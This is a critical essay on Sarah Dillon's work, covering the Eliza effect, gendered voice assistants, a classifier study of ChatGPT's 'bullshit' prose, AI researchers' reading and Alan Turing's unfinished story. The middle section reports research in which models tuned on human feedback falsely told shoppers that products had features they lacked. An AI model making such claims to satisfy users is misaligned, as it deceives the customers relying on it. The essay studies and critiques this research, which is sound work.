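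Dillon ends with voice assistants. Alexa, Siri, Cortana and the Royal Bank of Scotland's Cora all had female names, and their makers' marketing called them "she". Digital advisers in law, finance and medicine were more often male. Some companies had begun to change this, and in 2019 Google named new voices after colours. Dillon welcomes the change, but she thinks any voice will produce the Eliza effect. She draws on *Wired for Speech* (2005), in which Clifford Nass and Scott Brave explain that listeners apply the social rules they use with people to machines that talk. The experiments she cites on gender found that users prefer female voices for assistance and trust male voices more when a computer speaks with authority. They do not show that giving orders to Alexa changes how anyone treats women, the harm that critics of these products fear.

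### Do researchers intend the effect?

Hofstadter's preface is not enough to show that researchers intend the Eliza effect as well as benefit from it. He admits to a motive and acknowledges that vague wording lets readers go wrong. But a researcher who foresees a misunderstanding and does little to prevent it, though at fault, has not necessarily planned it. Dillon had been more cautious a few months earlier. In *'The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers'* (2019), the abstract of a Cambridge talk, she called Hofstadter's "inadvertent" an interesting caveat and mainly criticised him for neglecting the social consequences.

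Weizenbaum's early work gives her argument some support. Shrager quotes his 1962 article, "How to make a computer appear intelligent", about a program that played the board game gomoku. In it, Weizenbaum wrote that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program is "clearly setting out to fool some observers for some time". He suggested measuring success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they took to catch on. Weizenbaum wrote such programs himself, and here he accuses their programmers, though sarcastically, of intending to deceive.

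Dillon's charge of complicity fits Weizenbaum's own conduct with ELIZA less well. Shrager argues that Weizenbaum built the program as a platform for studying how people interpret machines. In the 1966 paper, Weizenbaum proposed experiments that would degrade ELIZA's performance step by step to find out when users stopped believing in it, and he ended by saying that he wanted to "rob ELIZA of the aura of magic". A researcher who creates an illusion to study it intends the illusion, but need not want the public to overrate the work. Weizenbaum never ran the experiments, so Shrager's account is a hypothesis, but it explains the paper better than Dillon's charge does.

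Intent is easier to establish for companies than for researchers. A firm that tests voices on customers and then gives its assistant a woman's name has chosen how it wants people to respond. To show that researchers made a similar choice, a historian would need drafts, letters or grant applications in which they compared different ways of describing a program.

### The gender report and the history seminar

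In *AI and Gender*, Collett and Dillon (2019) had already discussed voice assistants as part of a wider research agenda. Clementine Collett worked at the Intellectual Forum of Jesus College, Cambridge, and described the project in the college's *How does AI impact gender equality?* *AI and Gender* came out of a workshop at CFI on 20 February 2019, where seventeen speakers gave ten-minute talks and the participants then proposed research. Collett and Dillon settled on four subjects: gender theory in the design of AI, law and policy, biased data, and diversity in the AI workforce.

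Their most concrete evidence is about facial recognition. In the "Gender Shades" study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. More varied training data could narrow that gap. But Os Keyes argued at the workshop that software which sorts every face into male or female will still discriminate against trans people, because it treats gender as a feature of the body. Collett and Dillon therefore want researchers to ask where AI should not be used at all. The University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies' *Gender & Technology Research Project* describes a two-year Cambridge project on fairer AI that two of the report's reviewers, Jude Browne and Stephen Cave, went on to lead.

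From May 2020 to December 2021 Dillon and Richard Staley, of Cambridge's Department of History and Philosophy of Science, led a Mellon Sawyer Seminar called "Histories of Artificial Intelligence: A Genealogy of Power". In 2023 they edited a special issue of *BJHS Themes* under the same title with Syed Mustafa Ali, Stephanie Dick, Matthew Jones and Jonnie Penn. In the introduction the editors argue that the way scientists, companies and governments talk about AI "performatively creates and shapes the very phenomenon purportedly under analysis", meaning that the label influences what people fund, build and regulate. Dillon had made much the same criticism of Hofstadter and Weizenbaum, and her next project applied it to ChatGPT.

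### Chatbot tuning as paratext

In *The BS-meter* (2024), Trevisan, Giddens, Dillon and the Cambridge computer scientist Alan Blackwell ask why ChatGPT writes as it does. Blackwell had been making a related case on his own, arguing in *Re:Generating the Tools of Knowledge* (2024) that Western science has come to treat knowledge as the production of disembodied text. The four revised the preprint of *The BS-meter* in 2025, and Dillon's Cambridge profile lists a version for the journal *AI & Society*, dated August 2026 and subtitled "Detecting Politics and Labour through ChatGPT's Language".

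Trevisan and colleagues distinguish a chatbot's large language model, which has learned from a huge quantity of human writing to predict the next word, from what the company adds to make it converse. These additions are hidden instructions, guardrails and further training on people's ratings of the model's answers. The team compares them to a paratext, Genette's term for what surrounds a text and steers its reception, such as the title, preface, cover and publicity. Genette asked how people would read Joyce's *Ulysses* under another title. A company could similarly have put "given the statistical distribution of words" before every answer, an idea from the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, or stopped the chatbot from writing "I". The team thinks the present choices sustain the Eliza effect, as does calling a factual error a "hallucination", since only something with a mind can hallucinate.

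The comparison works well for the chatbot's name and its use of "I", but less well for the training. Training on ratings changes which words the model produces, so it is more like an editor rewriting *Ulysses* than like the book's title, which leaves Joyce's sentences unchanged.

The team also blames the additions for bullshit, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without concern for whether it is true, unlike a lie, which is meant to hide the truth. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by Hicks, Humphries and Slater, had applied the idea to large language models in general. Trevisan and colleagues argue more narrowly that the underlying model has absorbed many uses of language, from jokes to reports, and that the company's tuning favours bullshit.

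### The BS-meter

To measure this kind of language, Trevisan and colleagues collected 1,000 articles from *Nature* and asked GPT-4o, then the latest version of ChatGPT, to write articles with the same titles. Their prompts included the journal's instructions to authors. ChatGPT did not have the findings, so it made up data and filled the rest with vague scientific prose.

The team then trained two classifiers to tell the real articles from the imitations. The first, XGBoost, uses how distinctive particular words are. An early version relied on "figure" and "fig", which the plain-text imitations lacked, so the team removed those words. The second, a language model called RoBERTa, uses the contexts in which words appear. Both sorted the articles without error. The team converted each classifier's confidence into a score and averaged the two on a scale from 0, most like *Nature*, to 100, most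 like ChatGPT. The instrument's formal name, the Masterman Semantic Detector, honours Margaret Masterman, a Cambridge pioneer of machine translation who in 1961 called for a way to detect a text's message.

The first experiment followed George Orwell, who thought political prose obscure and everyday speech clear. Forty-five British party manifestos from 1945 to 2005 averaged 49.36, and 45 transcripts of ordinary speech averaged 9.40. The second used the anthropologist David Graeber's idea of a "bullshit job", one so pointless that even the person doing it cannot justify it. The team collected ten texts for each of Graeber's five types of job and ten for comparison, with these average scores:

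| Graeber's type | Texts chosen | Score | Comparison texts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flunkies | Biographies of chief executives | 54.96 | Biographies of engineers | 13.28 |
| Goons | Corporate mission statements | 62.43 | Whistleblowers, health educators, human rights groups | 40.22 |
| Duct tapers | Policies on delays, refunds and apologies | 42.50 | Instructions for repairs and building | 31.08 |
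| Box tickers | Texts by or about prize-winning compliance officers | 24.38 | Writing by farmers, nurses, builders and others | 20.71 |
| Taskmasters | Statements and blogs by leadership experts | 47.16 | Job descriptions in building, laundry and similar work | 25.14 |

The preprint gives overall averages of 52.47 and 28.87, but these rows average about 46.3 and 26.1. The box-ticker row is probably a misprint, because the preprint reports its difference of under four points as significant and the duct tapers' difference of more than eleven as not significant. Scores of about 55.3 and 34.6 in the box-ticker row would produce the overall averages given.

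### What the meter measures

Trevisan and colleagues sum up the first experiment as "politicians talk like ChatGPT", but their own scale does not support this. A score of 50 means that a text is equally like both training sets, so the average manifesto is very slightly closer to *Nature*. An average near 50 can also hide differences between manifestos or between the two classifiers, whose scores had a correlation of only 0.28. The experiment does show that manifestos are much more like ChatGPT's imitations than everyday speech is.

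Some of that difference probably comes from comparing writing with speech. The written comparison texts in the jobs experiment averaged 28.87, about three times the average for the transcripts. A better comparison for manifestos would be other public documents of the same period.

The jobs experiment avoids this problem, but it relies on the team's judgement of which texts belong to which jobs. Nobody asked the writers whether they thought their work was pointless, although Graeber's definition depends on their opinion. A compliance officer who has won a prize, for example, may well think the job is worthwhile. The high-scoring texts are mostly corporate publicity and the low-scoring ones mostly practical, so the meter may be detecting promotional prose. Some of the texts may also have been written by ChatGPT. An AI detector gave one comparison text, on building a wall, an 84 per cent chance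 of being machine-written, and if companies had used chatbots to write their mission statements, high scores would be expected.

The training data pose a more basic problem. ChatGPT wrote all the fabricated articles and scientists wrote all the genuine ones, so the classifiers could have learned to recognise only ChatGPT's style, and not disregard for the truth. Style and regard for truth can vary independently, and *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) treats tone and verbosity as separate categories from factuality. The team could test this by having ChatGPT write up real results from a scientist's notes and having scientists invent some. If the meter measures bullshit, the invented articles should score higher whoever wrote them. Trevisan and colleagues concede that it detects "some patterns of language use", without proving what they are. A group of students later reproduced the results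 with their own classifier, which makes a programming error less likely but does not show what the scores measure.

The team also did not test the claim about tuning with the meter, because they did not compare a chatbot with the same model before tuning. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, made this comparison with small open models from the Llama family. A model acted as a shopping assistant for a customer who wanted a certain feature, such as 5G on a phone. Before training on human feedback, one model claimed the product had the feature in 20.9 per cent of cases where it had no information about it, and in 11.8 per cent where its information showed the feature was missing. After training, the figures rose to 84.5 and 67.9 per cent.

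Liang and colleagues also propose a Bullshit Index that is closer to Frankfurt's definition. They use a multiple-choice question to find *p*, the probability the model assigns to a statement being true. They then record the model's claim to the user as *y*, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y* over many statements. An honest model has an *r* near 1 and a consistent liar has one near −1. Both score close to 0 because their claims depend on how likely they rate a statement to be true. A model whose claims are unrelated to *p* scores close to 1.

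These results support the suspicion that tuning encourages bullshit, at least when trainers reward immediate customer satisfaction, as they did here. Trainers who rewarded accuracy might get different results. Liang and colleagues also have to credit the model with something like beliefs to measure its indifference to them. Trevisan and colleagues would probably call that another case of the Eliza effect.

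### What more capable machines change

Some of the beliefs that Hofstadter listed as illusions in 1995 are now true. AI systems settled famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, so someone who says that computers reason abstractly and make discoveries is no longer reading too much into their output. Two assessments from 2024 are also out of date. Shrager wrote that language models were "essentially as lost as ELIZA" once a conversation changed direction, and Trevisan and colleagues cited OpenAI's talk of "reasoning" as language that encourages the Eliza effect.

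Hofstadter's definition still holds, because it depends on how much understanding people are warranted in attributing to a machine, and that can change. Checking a model's proof does not show whether the model understands the theorem. Weizenbaum (1967) argued in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that absolute understanding is impossible for people and machines alike, and that how much is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation. A proof serves its purpose if it is correct, but someone who confides in a chatbot, as Weizenbaum's secretary did, wants something else, and success in mathematics is no evidence that they are getting it.

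Dillon's questions about gender and commercial interest still apply to more capable systems. A company can market a very capable assistant as an obedient woman, and it profits from customers' trust whether or not that trust is warranted. Misplaced trust may become harder to notice, since people who have seen a system solve difficult problems have more reason to believe it when it is only guessing.

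## What AI researchers read, and what Turing read and wrote

Most of Dillon's work on AI concerns how stories and language affect the public. She has also studied how they affect scientists, first by interviewing AI researchers about their leisure reading and then by studying Alan Turing's. Both projects examine whether literature influences science, and both depend on what a critic can accept as evidence of that influence.

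### What would show influence

Scholars of literature and science have long maintained that each influences the other. In *On the influence of literature on science*, Dillon (2018) quotes Aldous Huxley, who wrote in 1963 that this "goes without saying". She also cites a 1978 survey of the field by G. S. Rousseau, who saw no reason to doubt the claim but noticed that scholars had investigated only the influence of science on literature in detail.

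People who argue for literature's influence usually tell an anecdote about an invention that came from a story. *Tell me what you read (or watch)* (Dillon, 2022) says that such direct influence is very rare, and that many of the anecdotes are apocryphal or less clear-cut than they sound. Arthur C. Clarke, for example, proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, when he was a young Royal Air Force officer, and not in his science fiction, as his reputation suggests. Clarke's fiction did inspire Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, to try to build a space elevator. Minsky spent six months working with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory on a pulley for hauling things into space, but they did not succeed.

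Only the satellite story is apocryphal. Minsky's elevator is a real case of influence, because a work of fiction changed what he worked on for half a year. A historian who looked only at successful inventions would miss it.

To show that a book influenced a scientist's work, a critic needs evidence that the scientist knew the book beforehand and that the book explains some feature of the work better than other likely sources do. Interviews are a good way to find out what people have read, but people often misjudge why they did something.

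### Twenty AI researchers and their books

For *What AI researchers read* (2023), Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about what they read for pleasure. They combined the answers with evidence others had published, and proposed that literature plays a role in six areas of the field: research focus, career choice, community formation, science communication, ethical thinking and the modelling of possible futures.

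The effects on research itself were mostly modest. A researcher in network technology said William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had not given his team its ideas, but had made them think about a cooler interface. Another, who worked on affective computing, which deals with human emotion, thought Agatha Christie's books had improved her understanding of how people behave. Isaac Asimov's robot stories had a larger effect on one interviewee, who named them as a key reason for wanting to become an expert in cognitive robotics, like Asimov's heroine Susan Calvin.

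Shared reading also helps to hold the research community together. One of the main British AI research centres has named two communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and a researcher took this as a sign that she should read them. When researchers talk to the public, they have to deal with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. Some use these stories as examples, and others start from them to explain how different the real science is.

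On ethical questions, the interviewees drew on much more than science fiction. One found that Andrei Tarkovsky's films helped them think about minds in a way that philosophy had not, and another said that Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* had encouraged ethical self-consciousness. Science fiction dominated again when they discussed the societies their research might lead to, a use of stories that Dillon and Craig call anticipation. Their examples included Banks's Culture novels and Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy. They also mentioned the lives and writings of the Bloomsbury group as a model for a future in which people no longer need to work.

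Judging by the interviews, the field's most influential stories appeared to be mainly by white Anglo-American men. Dillon worries that knowing these stories may bring some people into AI and keep others out. Christie, Flaubert and Tarkovsky do not fit that description, so individual researchers read more widely than the shared list suggests. But a newcomer is more likely to feel excluded by the books that everyone else seems to know.

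Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard call the study a pilot, and it cannot show how common any of these effects are because twenty people in one country are too few to represent the field. The participants also relied on memory, in some cases of books they had read when young. A roboticist who loves Asimov may remember the stories as the start of a career that had several causes, and a child who already liked robots would be more likely to pick up a book about them. A better test would record what a large group of pupils read before choosing their degrees, and which of them later go into AI. No larger study appears to have tested the six areas yet, although Dillon has asked for one covering other media, other groups of people and other sciences.

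Willard McCarty, who edited the journal that published the study, had a different reservation. In *AI & SF?* (2022), a message to an academic discussion group, he praised the study's rigour but called its question "biographical", and he was still looking for a comprehensive account of AI and science fiction. He quoted the computer scientist Hector Levesque, who defined AI as research into getting computers to "behave the way they do in the movies". If Levesque is partly right, films have helped to set the aim of the whole field. Interviews about favourite books would probably miss this influence, because individuals find it hard to notice an influence that everyone shares.

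In 2025 and 2026, AI researchers also began to test whether stories about AI in a language model's training text change how the model behaves, and some found that they do. Dillon's claim is about human readers, not language models.

Scholars can avoid relying on memory by working from archives. Wiscomb (2021), in *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, used the papers of Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, to study how literature shaped his life and work. This method covers only one person at a time, but the documents date from the time of the reading. Dillon has done something similar with Turing.

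### "Pryce's Buoy"

Turing had helped to break the German Enigma ciphers and was working on computers in Manchester when, in December 1951, he met a young man called Arnold Murray on the city's Oxford Road. He later reported a burglary linked to Murray, and the police discovered their relationship. A court convicted both men of gross indecency in March 1952, and Turing had to take hormones meant to suppress his sex drive. He died of cyanide poisoning in June 1954, aged 41.

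Turing's papers at King's College, Cambridge, include six handwritten pages of an untitled short story, usually known as "Pryce's Buoy". Dillon published a complete transcription and a study of it in *The Review of English Studies* in July 2026, with funding from her Leverhulme fellowship. According to the University of Cambridge's *Alan Turing's story* (2026), she thinks he wrote it in late 1952 or early 1953.

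The hero, Alec Pryce, is a scientist who has just finished a paper on interplanetary travel. He made his name in his twenties with an idea that everyone calls "Pryce's buoy", much as people speak of the Turing machine, and he enjoys the pun on "boy". After some Christmas shopping, he feels he has earned some fun and goes looking for a man. The story then shifts to the point of view of Ron Miller, who is unemployed and hopes to make some money from sex. The two exchange glances and size each other up on a park bench. Ron notices that Alec is shabby but probably well off, and Alec decides that Ron is "not a real beauty". They go to a restaurant, where the text stops mid-sentence at "Ron wouldn't".

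Those words are at the bottom right of the sixth page, which supports Dillon's view that the story was once longer. A lost sheet would make the text break off at the end of a page, whereas a writer who gave up in mid-sentence could have stopped anywhere on it. Dillon has wondered aloud whether Turing's mother censored the rest, but says she does not know.

### The debt to Angus Wilson

Dillon's main discovery is a source for part of the story, Angus Wilson's novel *Hemlock and After*. Wilson published it in July 1952, four months after Turing's conviction, and it shows gay men as an ordinary part of English social life. He had worked at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, at the same time as Turing, but they met only after the war, through friends at King's. Dillon argues that Turing "copied" one section of the novel, and she lists three kinds of parallel: the events come in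 the same order, many words and phrases are the same or very similar, and both narrators move between the characters' points of view (shifting focalisation).

Shifting focalisation is the weakest evidence, since novelists had been moving between their characters' minds for generations. Dillon says that Turing got the technique from Wilson, but he could have learned it from any of the other writers she compares him to. She likens the story's psychological insight to that of modernists such as Virginia Woolf, and its social realism to that of the nineteenth-century novelists Turing admired.

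The order of events is better evidence, but a pick-up naturally moves from a glance to a conversation to a meal. Turing could also draw on his own experience of taking Murray to lunch. Where Wilson's plot and Turing's memory agree, we cannot tell from the order which of them he was following. Stronger evidence would be an event that appears in both texts but was not required by either a pick-up or the meeting with Murray.

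The phrasing matters most. Repeated similarities of wording with a single section of one novel are hard to put down to chance, especially when the events also come in the same order. Words like "toffs" and "five bob" prove little, because two writers describing the same milieu in the same years would share some slang. To rule out shared convention, a critic could compare "Pryce's Buoy" in the same way with other fiction about men meeting men, including Wilson's earlier stories. If these matched it equally well, the phrases would be common to fiction on the subject rather than particular to *Hemlock and After*.

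Turing's friends remembered that he read gay fiction, including Wilson's. In a passage quoted in Nautilus' *A Forgotten Literary Window Into the Personal Life of Alan Turing* (2026), Dillon writes that it is "not unreasonable to think" he read the new novel closely when it came out. This is a good guess based on his tastes, but still a guess, so the argument depends mostly on the parallels between the novel and Turing's story. If those hold, he cannot have written the story before July 1952, which fits Dillon's date.

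Another possible source is E. M. Forster's *Maurice*, in which the hero's lover is a gamekeeper called Alec. Archivists at King's College, Cambridge had compared Turing's story to it some years earlier. Forster drafted *Maurice* in 1913 but it did not appear until 1971, so the archivists suggested that Turing might have heard of the manuscript from P. N. Furbank, a friend of both men. They traced the character's surname, Pryce, to Maurice Pryce, a physicist Turing knew at Cambridge. The theory is possible, but it requires Turing to have known about an unpublished book. A simpler explanation for the name is that Alec sounds like Alan, just as Ron Miller sounds like Arnold Murray. Turing could also have used both sources, taking a name from Forster and a scene from Wilson.

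Dillon does not think less of Turing for copying, which she calls "a kind of scaffolding" for a beginner. She points out that he added Ron's thoughts about his own life and his envy of Eric, a more effeminate acquaintance who does well with rich men. Stories of the time about pick-ups across class lines seldom gave the poorer man so much of a social world, and Dillon believes that Turing was starting to challenge them. She admits that he may have overused "rather", which appears three times in a single sentence about Alec's fondness for "crackpot problems" and radio broadcasts.

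### What was already known

"Pryce's Buoy" was little known in July 2026, although Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges had said much of this long before. In a 2003 talk, *Alan Turing at the Imperial War Museum and Europride*, he mentioned that Turing had begun a short story "modelled on Angus Wilson's", of which only the first pages survive. Rucker (2010), a science fiction writer who was working on a novel about Turing, read the manuscript in the online Turing archive and quoted from it in a blog post, *What Was Alan Turing Really Like?* He placed the story in 1953 and connected it with Turing's psychotherapy.

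Dillon's contribution is therefore narrower than some headlines suggested, though still substantial. Hodges's phrase most naturally refers to Wilson's short stories, whereas Dillon names a particular section of a novel. She was also the first literary scholar to study Turing's story closely. She blames his difficult handwriting for its neglect, according to For Reading Addicts' *Short story by Alan Turing offers new insight* (2026).

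The press welcomed her study, mainly for its picture of Turing. PinkNews' *Resurfaced Alan Turing short story sheds light on how he felt* (2026), Popular Science and Nautilus all repeated her description of him as "playful, funny, cheeky" and fond of sex. None of them quoted another Turing scholar, so their agreement adds no evidence for her description. Popular Science presented Dillon's remark about Turing's mother as something that "scholars" wonder about.

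Dillon presents this Turing as a correction to the stereotype of an isolated man who cared only about logic and numbers. The correction applies more to the popular image from the film *The Imitation Game* than to the biographers' accounts. Hodges had already described Turing joking in the Manchester computer laboratory about his coming trial. Shortly before the trial, Turing sent a friend a mock syllogism: Turing believes machines think, Turing lies with men, therefore machines do not think. But Hodges also thought that Turing was "completely isolated" at the end, because no one person knew all the parts of his life. Someone can be funny in company and still be isolated in this sense, so a comic story does not settle whether Turing was.

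Dillon's two main arguments are also in tension. She has no doubt that the story is a direct fictionalisation of Turing's encounter with Murray, and she uses it as evidence of Turing's character. But the more of it he copied from Wilson, the less we can learn about him from any given line. In her essay on H.D.'s "Murex", Dillon had warned critics against reading a story only for its author's life. The safest evidence for her view of Turing's character is what he did not take from Wilson, such as Ron's thoughts about Eric.

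### Two books in progress

If Dillon is right, *Hemlock and After* influenced Turing's fiction, not his science. She is working on the harder case, that literature influenced his science, in *Turing's Literature*. This academic book covers the years from May 1949, when the new computers at Manchester and Cambridge were both running, to Turing's death. According to Dillon's profile, some of his "seminal contributions" in this period were "humanistic rather than scientific".

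Dillon plans to support this with new readings of Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", where he proposed what people now call the Turing test, and of his BBC talk "Can Digital Computers Think?" She will read both alongside the philosopher Dorothy Emmet, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, and Samuel Butler and George Bernard Shaw, who both imagined intelligent machines. When she discusses Turing's fiction, she will consider the novelist Fred Clayton as well as Wilson. A chapter called "What Turing Read" is due in a Cambridge companion to literature and AI in spring 2027.

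So far her published evidence is the article on "Pryce's Buoy", which shows that Turing took fiction seriously enough to imitate it. It cannot support the larger claim, because an unfinished, unpublished story was not a seminal contribution. The 1950 paper is more promising. Turing lists Butler's *Erewhon* among his references. He also responds to Jefferson, who had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet out of its own thoughts and feelings, with a short imaginary conversation in which an examiner questions a machine about the wording of its sonnet. Turing plainly used literature to make his argument, but to show that it shaped the argument, Dillon would need to find something in the paper that his mathematics and his debates with colleagues do not explain as well.

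The phrase "humanistic rather than scientific" is also an odd choice for her. When she announced the story, she said that people should stop treating the literary and the scientific as opposites, and a scholar of Derrida would normally be suspicious of such an opposition. Turing's 1950 paper fits her general view better than it fits this phrase, because its case for thinking machines rests on the theory of computation as well as on imagined conversations.

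The other book, *Turing and Me*, is for a wider audience. It mixes biography, memoir and criticism in a series of essays about what Dillon calls her "love affair with Turing", including resonances between their lives that she has "found (or perhaps invented)". She can leave open which it was in a memoir, but in *Turing's Literature* she also hopes to show how scholars can study influence rigorously, so she will have to say which connections she found and how she knows.
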